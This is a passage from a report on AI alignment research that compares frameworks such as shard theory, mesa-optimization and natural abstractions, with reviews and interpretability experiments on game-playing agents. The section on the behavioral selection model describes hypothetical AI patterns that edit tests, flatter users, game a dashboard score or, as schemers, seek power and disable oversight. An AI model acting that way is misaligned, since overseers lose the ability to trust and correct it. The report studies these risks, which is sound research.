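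Several commenters agreed that the words are suggestive, but not that the case for risk depends on them. One defended the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument about AIs that learn to pursue reward, saying it would stand even if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought it was harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals without the word. Another commenter preferred to correct arguments rather than language. He uses "expectation" to mean an average weighted by probability, and he didn't want to have to prove each time that he wasn't attributing an inner life to a program.

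We can test the frameworks with the same substitution. Without words like "goal" and "character", mesa-optimization is the possibility that a network always compares actions by their effect on the same quantity. Shard theory is the claim that different computations affect the network's actions in different situations, depending on which ones training strengthened. Simulator theory is the claim that the network's output resembles what some writer in its training data would produce, and changes when the text implies a different writer. These statements still lead to different expectations about the dashboard, so the frameworks disagree about more than words.

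Some disputes do disappear. The question of whether the test-editing agent "really wants" reward becomes a set of questions about what it would do under particular conditions. The distinction between a shard and a mesa-objective also becomes less clear, because Turner uses "shard" for any learned influence on decisions. A single shard that was active in every context and controlled all planning would be hard to tell apart from a mesa-objective. The remaining question is how many such influences a network has and how widely each one operates.

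Newer work has the same terminology problem. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space* uses "motivations" to mean the high-level features with which a network simulates personas, so it has to distinguish them from the "motivations" in the behavioral selection model.

### The behavioral selection model

"The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations," published by the safety research organization Redwood Research in late 2025, comes closest to putting several of the frameworks on one scale. A follow-up by the same author, "Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model," explains that training selects among "cognitive patterns" that could drive an AI's behavior. The model is used to predict which patterns would act during training in ways that cause training to keep them, so that they still have influence when people use the AI. A graph traces the consequences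 of a pattern's actions, including whether the pattern keeps that influence.

The patterns aim for different consequences. "Kludges" often aim for early steps that lead to selection, such as hardcoding test cases or flattering the user. "Fitness-seekers" aim for influence after training or for something just before that influence, such as reward. "Schemers" want influence as a means to long-term power, which they can use for almost any goal. Kludges are close to what shard theory predicts. Fitness-seekers include the reward optimizers that Turner thought ordinary training wouldn't produce, and schemers are deceptive mesa-optimizers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends.

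If one behavior is best for getting selected, the most successful patterns all behave that way in training, so they all edit the tests. They behave differently in the database job. A kludge is unlikely to devise a strategy far from anything in its training. A fitness-seeker alters the dashboard if that improves its score, and a schemer may look for ways to disable oversight altogether. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* makes a related criticism of research on personas, much of which catalogues what models do across sampled prompts. Such a catalogue can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behavior, so researchers also need to examine the model's internals and run experiments that bring the possible motives into conflict.

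Natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism do not fit on this scale, because neither is about which motives training selects. Simulator theory fits only loosely. A persona could be one of the competing patterns, but Marks and colleagues explain an assistant's behavior largely by the characters the model learned before that competition began. They use a different scale, based on where an assistant's agency comes from. At one end, the language model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, much like a deceptive mesa-optimizer. At the other, it is a neutral simulation engine and any goals belong to the character, as janus proposed. In between, a simple mechanism acquired in later training determines which persona appears.

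The follow-up also says that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations, even though reflection might be their main cause. Turner and his critics disagree about this effect of reflection.

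## How often have their authors engaged with one another's work?

Much of the argument over shards and reflection took place in comment threads, where people choose which points to answer and when to stop. A full review takes more work, because someone outside the framework has to read most of its author's writing, check the reasoning and publish an assessment. The author then has something definite to answer. Two such reviews of natural abstractions appeared in March 2023, and Wentworth replied to both. These reviews are the best evidence against the claim that alignment researchers ignore one another's theories, although neither came from anyone who had proposed a rival framework.

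### Writing out Wentworth's proofs

By 2023 Wentworth had spread his ideas over a long series of posts, and much of his mathematics existed only as proof sketches. Erik Jenner and colleagues set out to describe all of it in a form he would recognize before they criticized it. Jenner divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into nine smaller claims, and the group checked their understanding with Wentworth in person. Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan each turned one of his sketches into a full proof.

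Chan proved the Telephone theorem, named after the children's game of whispering a message down a line. It applies to a system whose parts form a chain, each influencing the next. No link can add information about the starting point, so the amount of that information falls or stays the same at each step. Wentworth concluded that in the long run all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only quantities that are exactly equal from one link to the next are conserved.

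Suppose each player passes on a yes or a no and gets it wrong 10% of the time. A player two steps from the source has the right answer 82% of the time, and a player ten steps away has it about 55% of the time. As the number of steps grows, the answer's accuracy approaches that of a coin toss, so the theorem classes the message as lost, even though anyone near the source could have used it. Erik and colleagues make the same objection with the example of a gear. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, and most of the concepts people care about are local in the same way.

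The definitions also depend on how one describes the system. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a line or both to the right. Each particle's position then reveals which side the other is on, so the side is redundant information. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and separation. The separation reveals nothing about the side, so this description has no such redundancy, even though the particles themselves have not changed.

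Information theory also fails to account for how hard information is to extract. A one-way function scrambles data so that anyone can compute the result but nobody can feasibly reverse it. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, so Wentworth's measures treat the two as equivalent. But if an AI stored human concepts in that form, engineers could not read them.

Erik and colleagues worried most that readers would take the theorems as support for claims the theorems don't address. No theorem showed that learning systems acquire these abstractions, or that the abstractions come in separate units. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a small summary captures whatever matters far away, but his theorems didn't cover the summary's size. He regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical and had developed the theory to test it. In April, September and December 2021,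 he was optimistic about running experiments soon, but there had been no major test by March 2023.

In one post, Wentworth wrote that he would ignore some subtleties and hope that a mathematician came along to clean them up, but nobody had. The Telephone theorem had been public for about a year and a half before Chan wrote out its proof. Wentworth also told the reviewers that his proof sketch for another theorem, about redundant information, was incorrect and that the theorem might be false.

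### Soares's questions

Nate Soares of MIRI had pursued the same goal some years earlier and hoped Wentworth would get further. He explained the goal using the example of a box of gas. Anyone predicting the velocity of one particle after a long time has to simulate the whole box exactly or fall back on the average energy, because almost nothing in between is useful. A superintelligence would therefore use the concept of energy too. Soares hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be a little like energy in this way.

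In 2022 Soares and Wentworth arranged to share a flight across the country. Airline mishaps stretched the journey to about 36 hours, during which Soares kept asking questions, and they also argued at length online. Soares focused on a theorem about an infinite set of variables. The theorem considers a process that picks one variable at random, draws a new value for it based on the values of all the others, and repeats until the distribution settles. Any information that survives must be present in several variables at once. Wentworth claimed that, given the surviving information, variables far enough along any sequence reveal almost nothing more about a given quantity.

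Soares eventually constructed an example in which the amount of information shared in the infinite case differed from the limit of the amounts shared in finite cases. Wentworth agreed that this could happen. The theorem therefore gave no guidance about any finite collection, including windows, which Soares pointed out are finite in number.

They also discussed the theorem that Lang later proved in full, a generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics. Estimating a coin's bias from a thousand flips requires only the number of heads. Roughly, under the theorem, if a short summary like this captures all the information that many observations contain about a hidden quantity, the observations must follow one of a family of convenient distributions. Wentworth hoped that this would make abstractions easier to compute.

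Soares objected that the theorem assumes a short summary exists, and he wanted to know why the world contains so many of them. Wentworth had reasons to think the hidden quantity was small, but that doesn't guarantee a short summary of what the observations reveal about it. Wentworth admitted that he had kept failing to distinguish the two. He called this "a great big gap in the current theorems".

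Soares meant to write a thorough review of Wentworth's work, but after about a year he gave up and published rough notes that included part of a chat log. He thought Wentworth's intuitions were good but the technical results were oversold.

### Alice, Bob and the market

Soares had more success with Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of capable systems than agents with utility functions. Wentworth had argued for this partly in a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares continued the argument with Wentworth the next morning and wrote up both conversations in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023).

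Wentworth started from the fact that nobody can drain a good market of resources through a clever series of trades. A system with this property acts like an agent with a utility function only if it also never passes up a sure gain. Markets seem to fail that second condition because their choices depend on who owns what. In one example from the dialogue, two markets both price one mushroom at three peppers, and someone offers each of them 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The first market accepts because almost all its wealth belongs to Alice, who prefers peppers, while the second refuses because almost all its wealth belongs to Bob, who prefers mushrooms.

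Soares replied that the market might have preferences about who gets which goods, as well as about the totals. Wentworth then gave an example that allowed for such preferences. In one trade, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off.

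Soares answered that sensible traders would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, so that each ended up with one more. A ban on side payments wouldn't necessarily stop them. Suppose Alice and Bob know they will face one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other, the reverse happens. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

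Both men changed their positions. Wentworth gave up the claim that a group of intelligent agents can't act as a single agent. He kept the narrower claim that many real systems, including most people, are better described as systems that can't be drained of resources than as agents, because their parts, such as a pancreas and a thalamus, don't arrange side payments with each other. Soares admitted that he had sometimes treated arguments about draining resources as proving more than they do. He also said that the abstract version of his objection had failed several times before he found the example with two people. When he asked Wentworth about the write-up, Wentworth said that it never misrepresented his views in any important way.

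### What Wentworth conceded

Wentworth agreed with much of what Erik and colleagues had written. He said that finite cases had been a major focus of his work for the previous couple of months, and that the problem of encoding had been his main focus for the past month. He admitted that he had been overexcited when he wrote "basically proven".

Wentworth disagreed about the choice of variables. He thought physics supplies a preferred way to divide up the world, because things mostly affect their neighbors, and that no learner would naturally use a variable that mixed the states of five distant places. One reviewer doubted this, since physicists routinely describe a large number of particles by their center of mass. A physicist who joined the discussion gave Wentworth some support. The physicist worked on how to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction, where the choice of variables causes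 a similar difficulty, and he and several others were using location in space to settle it.

They also disagreed about rigor. Wentworth thought academics formalize too early, to make their work easy to defend, and he preferred to wait until he had found the right formal setting. The reviewer had some sympathy for this but said Wentworth's posts gave the impression that most of the theoretical work was finished, while the reviewer thought most of it was still to come. Wentworth replied, "Perhaps your instincts here are better than mine!"

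Wentworth's response to Soares was more guarded. Soares had suggested a charitable reading, that Wentworth offered his theorems only as suggestive and never meant them to persuade anyone, but Wentworth rejected it when he saw a draft. In the comments, he explained that he and Soares had talked when his opinion of his own results was at its highest, partly because of Soares's input, and that he had underestimated how hard finite cases would be. He doubted that this fully accounted for their different impressions. Another forum user asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two and had never felt misled, because Wentworth always described the mathematics as unfinished, a caveat that people who had read only the posts would not have heard.

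### Did natural latents repair the faults?

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper on natural latents fixes the problem with finite cases, which Soares had called fatal and Wentworth had worked on for at least two years. Its main theorem applies to two ordinary batches of coin flips and gives the size of the error in bits, without taking a limit.

Most of the other problems remain. The translation theorem still assumes a given division of the world into observations. It shows that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but computing Alice's from Bob's could still take an impossible amount of computation, just as a scrambled message can determine the original without being feasible to unscramble. Wentworth and Lorell don't explain why natural latents should be common in the world, which is close to what Soares had asked. They also have no proof or experiment showing that trained networks learn them.

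### Diamonds and unanswered questions

Soares also criticized shard theory, more briefly. He praised the concreteness of Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds, then listed the places where he expected the plan to fail.

He thought that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot that steers toward diamonds but never learns to think. If the trainers added tasks that required thinking, the rewards would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the goals related to diamonds might be wrong, and the AI might value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.

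Soares then asked what such an AI would do once it examined its own values. He compared this to the way people's concern for others depends on the situation. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but someone could still drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people, or might decide that people nearby matter less than they had seemed to. People don't always side with their strongest feeling. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group, and has only a faint doubt about it, may end up keeping the doubt and losing the enjoyment. Soares found almost nothing in Turner's essay to show that an AI would resolve such conflicts in favor of diamonds.

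Finally, he objected that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI researchers had originally asked how to build an AI that definitely maximizes one simple thing, because a solution would show how to aim an AI at a target in general. A plan that produced some diamonds along with many other things would not show how to do that.

In a December 2022 note, which he may or may not have meant as a reply, Turner said that he wasn't trying to produce a diamond maximizer. This confirms that he and Soares were working on different problems. The note doesn't settle whether concern for diamonds would survive reflection, which matters for both. Turner's argument that agents protect their values is relevant, but Soares was asking which values would prevail when several conflict.

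A commenter on another thread asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become an expected utility maximizer. The commenter had asked this before and complained that none of shard theory's main proponents had answered, though perhaps they hadn't seen the question. This time a shard theorist replied at length, agreeing that many such agents would end up maximizing a utility function but arguing that the shards would choose the function to serve themselves. If an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, for example, its dog shard might make it daydream at work, leaving it with fewer of both. Its shards would therefore favor a way of making decisions that kept them from interfering with one another. They would reject any utility function they could foresee filling the universe with tiny imitations of dogs and diamonds.

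The commenter then asked what would happen if the shards weren't clever enough to choose well, if they chose a function that suited the AI but not people, or if competition forced AIs to become optimizers before they were ready. These questions matter more for safety than the original one, and the shard theorist's reply had not dealt with any of them. Still, the exchange shows that one can infer little from a missing reply, since the original question looked like evidence that shard theorists avoided criticism until one of them answered it.

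### Infra-Bayesianism's reviewers

Infra-Bayesianism has had similar reviews. *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, lists Steven Byrnes's long discussion of Kosoy's views on AI safety, from September 2021, and David Matolcsi's "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism", from February 2023. Matolcsi published a second post alongside his review, on what the theory's performance guarantees amount to. The index also lists "Against Infrabayesianism", a one-minute read from July 2025 that readers voted down to −15.

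Matolcsi's best-documented objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of infra-Bayesianism that describes how an agent can reason about a physical universe that contains it. Kosoy and Appel published the extension in November 2021, and Kosoy discussed it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). It implies the monotonicity principle, which says that such an agent can only act as if nothing that happens ever has negative value. The agent therefore can't rank a world with one more suffering person below the same world without that person. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), Matolcsi argues that infra-Bayesianism itself has the same consequence under some extra assumptions he considers reasonable. He regards this as a significant flaw in the theory's applicability.

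Kosoy had already called the conflict between monotonicity and human preferences the strongest objection to physicalism, a year after she published the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, but she kept physicalism as her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. She and her critic agreed that the conflict was a problem but disagreed about how much it should count against the theory.

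People have written far more explanations of infra-Bayesianism than criticisms of it. Researchers call such explanations distillations, meaning rewrites of someone else's research that help others understand, check and use it. An early one, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), appeared five months after the original sequence, and at least six other people, not counting Kosoy and Appel, have since written introductions.

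### When the founders read each other

In a few cases, authors have also engaged with frameworks other than their own. On 25 March 2023, the same month as the two reviews of his own work, Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and he announced the result that May.

In LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, Kosoy called the assessment of natural abstractions by Erik and colleagues a great review and added a criticism from her own field. She argued that if all minds learn the same abstractions, the theory has to study learning itself, including how much data and computation it takes to learn a given abstraction. She also connected the theory to her informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe with similar information should eventually reach similar beliefs. Similar beliefs wouldn't be enough for natural abstractions,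 because two agents can believe the same things in different internal languages. She suggested that efficient learners might also need a common kind of language, and that Wentworth's diagrams of variables might be a rough version of it.

Her comment, a few paragraphs long, does more to join two of the frameworks than either of the full reviews. Like the dialogue in which Turner and Hubinger worked out where they disagreed, it shows that the founders could engage with one another's ideas when they chose to.

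### The labor of a full review

The natural abstractions reviews show how much time this work takes. Soares had already thought about the problem himself and had Wentworth's attention for a day and a half, but still couldn't finish. Erik and colleagues divided the work among three people, one of whom did it as part of a training programme, and put much of the mathematics in a separate appendix. They also needed Wentworth's help, because some of the most important facts, such as the failure of a proof he had mentioned in 2022, had come up only in private.

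Infra-Bayesianism takes even more work to read. The introduction to the original sequence has 62 comments on LessWrong. The next post, on the basic mathematics, has 20, the one on decision theory has 7, and a later one on more advanced mathematics has 1. The drop suggests that few people got far enough to raise objections, though some may have read without commenting. Appel and Kosoy, who sign the sequence as Diffractor and Vanessa, no longer recommend it as an introduction because its notation is obsolete, so a reviewer also has to find out which version of the theory is current.

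It isn't clear that the effort is worthwhile. One of Wentworth's three reviewers later wrote that he still stood by his criticisms but was less sure the review had been useful. He regretted that its thoroughness had hidden how much less optimistic he was than Wentworth, and said he would now concentrate on a few important points. A reader, however, said the review was the first single post he could give people that made them understand Wentworth's hypothesis.

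| Framework | Full outside reviews | Shorter criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Erik and colleagues; Soares | Byrnes; Charlie Steiner |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Byrnes, on Kosoy's wider views; Matolcsi | Matolcsi's post on monotonicity |
| Shard theory | Chan's summary and appraisal, written as LawrenceC | Soares on diamonds |
| Simulator theory | None known | Habryka's comments |
| Mesa-optimization | None known | Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment |

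This is a count of known cases, not a measured rate. It doesn't come from a systematic search of the forums, which might well turn up more, especially for the last three frameworks. It also leaves out interviews such as those on AXRP, where Filan questioned authors from at least four of the five frameworks at length without publishing a verdict.

Even so, the two most mathematical frameworks have some of the most detailed reviews, which is surprising if difficulty is the main obstacle. This may be because theorems give a reviewer something definite to check. Soares could show that a result failed to cover finite cases, and Matolcsi could trace an unwelcome conclusion back to the theory's assumptions. A reviewer of shard theory in 2022 had no precise definition of a shard, so any objection might address a version of the theory that its authors didn't hold.

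## What did experiments on game-playing agents decide?

Alignment researchers disagree about the purpose of experiments as well as about theory. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when writers could not assume that readers shared their starting points. Each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations, chose his own experiments, and wrote as much for rival schools as about nature. Wentworth thinks alignment is in the same position. He advises researchers to work hard at explaining their frames, the concepts they use to think about the problem, because he believes this is how a field eventually gets a paradigm.

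Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. On Kwa's reading, researchers should ask people with other frames which problems matter, then use their own frames to solve them. He suggested trying problems that Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau would all consider important. None of the five founded a framework in this report.

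If Wentworth is right, a researcher can use an experiment to demonstrate a frame and may choose whichever system shows it most clearly. If Kwa is right, other people choose the problem, and a result counts when someone who rejects the frame still finds it impressive. Agents that play simple games are well suited to seeking such results because they take little compute to train and are small enough for researchers to study their internals.

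### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels that varied widely, except that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. The agents kept their skills in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place, a failure the researchers called goal misgeneralization.

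More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also came to pursue the coin when it kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward.

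The coin had some effect on the original agent, so "moving right" doesn't fully describe its goal. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident, and their agent reached it somewhat more often. The training method also produced a critic, an estimate of future reward that helps to adjust the policy, and the critic had learned something different from the policy. It gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

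Mesa-optimization came closest to predicting these results. Two of the other experiments in the paper used designs that Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had proposed in forum posts on the subject. In Hubinger's, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. In Barnett's, an agent used keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest it opened. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. A third experiment resembled the 2019 example of red doors. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

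Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, because a network can pursue the wrong goal without running a search. Their formal test for goal-directed behavior compares how likely the agent's path is if it came from some agent pursuing a reward with how likely it is if it came from some fixed policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. Because the test uses only behavior and not the network's internals, a set of reflexes could pass it if they reliably led to one place.

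Shard theory didn't exist when the paper first appeared, but it explains the CoinRun results as well as mesa-optimization does, because reward had strengthened the agent's tendency to move right in levels of this kind. Both frameworks deny that an agent must adopt its training reward as its goal. The results therefore count against people who expected the agent to do so, but they give no reason to prefer either framework.

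### A mouse that wants two things

In Hubinger's version of the maze, reaching the corner always meant reaching the cheese. Langosco and colleagues also trained mice in mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere in a larger region at the top right, so going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward. The mice kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

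Turner's group studied one of these networks, trained on mazes with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) and no memory. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran it on about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time.

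Turner had proposed testing one of these distances before the project began. A conventional reinforcement learner that prefers its reward sooner should respond to how many steps away the cheese is. If a wall makes nearby cheese take as many steps to reach as distant cheese, the nearby cheese should be no more attractive. Turner used shard theory to predict that straight-line distance would still matter after accounting for the number of steps. This prediction can distinguish shard theory from a rival, but that rival is the conventional picture of a reward maximizer.

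The first analysis supported him. But the two distances were highly correlated, at 0.886, and leaving either one out of the statistical model lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance did not improve some of the predictions. The team reported this the month after its first announcement and called the evidence for the effect weak. Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result. The October paper presented the effect more confidently, as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, and described the findings as mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks.

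The distance between the cheese and the corner had a stronger and more reliable effect. The mouse would detour four squares for cheese near the corner but wouldn't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner. Shard theory explains this neatly, because reward had strengthened cheese-seeking only near the corner. The team also described a utility function that might produce the same behavior, with value that rises as the mouse gets closer to the corner and a fixed bonus for cheese. They doubted it would fit the data in detail but hadn't tested it.

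### Changing the mouse's destination

About halfway through, the network computes 32,768 numbers, called activations, from each image of the maze. They form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each. The team found eleven channels whose positive values tracked the cheese's location. To check what these channels were doing, the team replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

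The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to a large positive value, and the mouse often went to the part of the maze matching that activation's position instead of to the cheese. They measured their control by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gave to each step of the direct route to the target square. The average over every square in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. A policy that gave each step a probability of 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong turn only about 1% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

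They could also make the mouse mostly ignore cheese. They recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the second set from the first to get a "cheese vector". If two activations were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the vector would be (1, 1). The team computed the vector with the mouse at its starting square and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the mouse could already see the cheese.

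In the comments under the team's forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, since it might only record where the cheese is. A team member answered that different channels seemed to start different computations, each of which favored cheese under slightly different conditions. Another reply was that any motivation will look like ordinary computation once someone has taken it apart. The reader accepted this but doubted that editing an agent's beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent with complicated plans.

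The reader's objection also limits what the edits show about the frameworks. A mesa-optimizer that searched for the best route to the cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone changed its record of where the cheese was, so successfully steering the mouse is compatible with both a shard and a search. The mouse's behavior at the forks is better evidence for several goals.

### What forecasters expected

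Shortly before the team published, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, invited readers to record their forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. One question asked whether the network had a "single mesa objective" that it planned over, several goals active in different contexts, or something weirder. Four people gave a numerical forecast for the single objective.

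| Forecaster | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | no number | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Turner's team concluded that the network had several contextual goals, which makes B the most successful forecaster. A had declined to give a number for that option because the answer depended on the definition. On two questions about what the team would conclude, A wrote "conclude what you want". This complaint was reasonable, because the people who proposed shard theory were also judging whether they had found shards, with no agreed test for distinguishing several goals from one strange goal. They had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and had dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. Just before publishing, they realized this was a mistake and the mouse's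 goals were more complicated.

Other forecasts are hard to score. The questionnaire asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations in at least 75% of mazes by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations. Five forecasts ranged from 1% to 40%. The team's edit changed only one activation, or 0.003% of the total, but it didn't work for every destination, and the March post did not measure how many mazes would have counted. Another reader was 75% confident that the team couldn't easily send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. A team member guessed that the success rate was roughly 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. The post also left several questions for later, including how often the policy chose the action its own critic valued most.

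The low forecasts for a single objective are weak evidence against mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues had expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and a member of Turner's team later said that search is very awkward to represent in a network of this type. If the architecture nearly rules out search, we can infer little about networks that could run a search from failing to find one here.

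In the comments, one defender of shard theory argued that the experiment also refuted a broader view, that training selects goals that maximize reward and uses the network's other tendencies only to break ties. Going to the corner region doesn't maximize reward in training, because the mouse still has to find the cheese once it gets there, so this view should predict a mouse that always goes to the cheese. A reader replied, "Does anyone do this?" and said that, taken literally, the view would predict a network that memorizes its training data, which the reader had never seen anyone predict. The experiment did refute this extreme view, but nobody in the discussion defended it.

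Another critic offered a bet that would have been more informative. This critic expected stronger learning algorithms to produce agents that simply pursue cheese, and predicted at even odds that a larger version of DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. The team member who replied would have been somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%. The two sides nearly had a shared testbed, because the code for both the algorithm and the maze was available, but nobody in the thread reported running the experiment. The critic also predicted that a mouse trained on cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region would find it in more than 95% of test mazes. The team member called this a "nice prediction" and pointed to results that Langosco and colleagues had already published, but both the critic and the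 team member thought the test was weak because a region that size covers most or all of many mazes.

The clearest changes of mind were Turner's own, about the editing technique. Early in the project, he gave a 60% probability that similar edits could quickly change what language models value. He lowered this to 35% after some other vectors failed on the mouse, then raised it to 65% a few days later after further results. Steering models by editing their activations has since become its own field, and Turner has complained that its researchers rarely cite the maze work. By Kwa's standard, this field may be the project's greatest success, but people can use the technique without believing anything about shards.

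### Looking ahead in chess

The mouse had no obvious plan. To find out whether trained networks ever learn to plan, researchers studied games that are hard to play without thinking ahead. Erik Jenner, a reviewer of Wentworth's work, studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search program written by engineers, so Jenner's group examined the network alone, which suggests a move after processing the board once.

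In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the chess network Leela on tactical puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. Because Leela processes each square of the board separately, they could replace the activations on individual squares to see which ones mattered. Replacing those on squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Some parts of the network moved information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A probe, a small program trained to read the network's activations, could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

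Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also considered more than one line of play, which is closer to a search than following a single line. Cruz also found that the look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

A network can look ahead without the look-ahead deciding its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network fails to settle on the correct move, to find out whether the look-ahead had broken down or been overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, it is overridden by learned priors, or general habits about which moves are good. Such a network contains part of what Hubinger and colleagues described, but its actions don't always follow from a search. That is closer to shard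 theory, in which influences compete for control, although Jenner's and Cruz's results would fit a mesa-optimizer just as well.

### Plans in Sokoban

The best candidates for a mesa-optimizer come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push against a wall can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network with a memory that it updates at every step. They could read its plan from its activations and predict its actions about 50 steps in advance. The plan grew longer and better over the first few steps. The agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network time to compute, and the researchers showed that training encouraged the pacing.

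In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that played a box-pushing game but had not been given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They trained probes to find concepts that a planner would need, watched plans form in the agent's activations, and checked that altering the plans changed its behavior. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better with extra time to compute. The algorithm resembled a search that works both forward from the boxes and backward from their destinations. If a box is six squares from its destination and the path grows by one square per round from each end, the ends meet after three rounds, whereas a search from one end would take six.

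Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of the mechanism. Certain channels store planned moves. For example, a high value at one location in the "push right" channel means that a box there will go right. The network's filters encode how each push changes a box's position, which lets them extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. Obstacles get negative values, which discourage paths through them.

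This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce something like a search, but the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues call the algorithm "planning-like". In their 2025 summary, they describe paths that grow from boxes and goals but don't mention a separate score for comparing finished plans. The network qualifies as a mesa-optimizer on a loose reading of the definition, in which the marked squares serve as the objective, but it hasn't been shown to qualify on a strict one.

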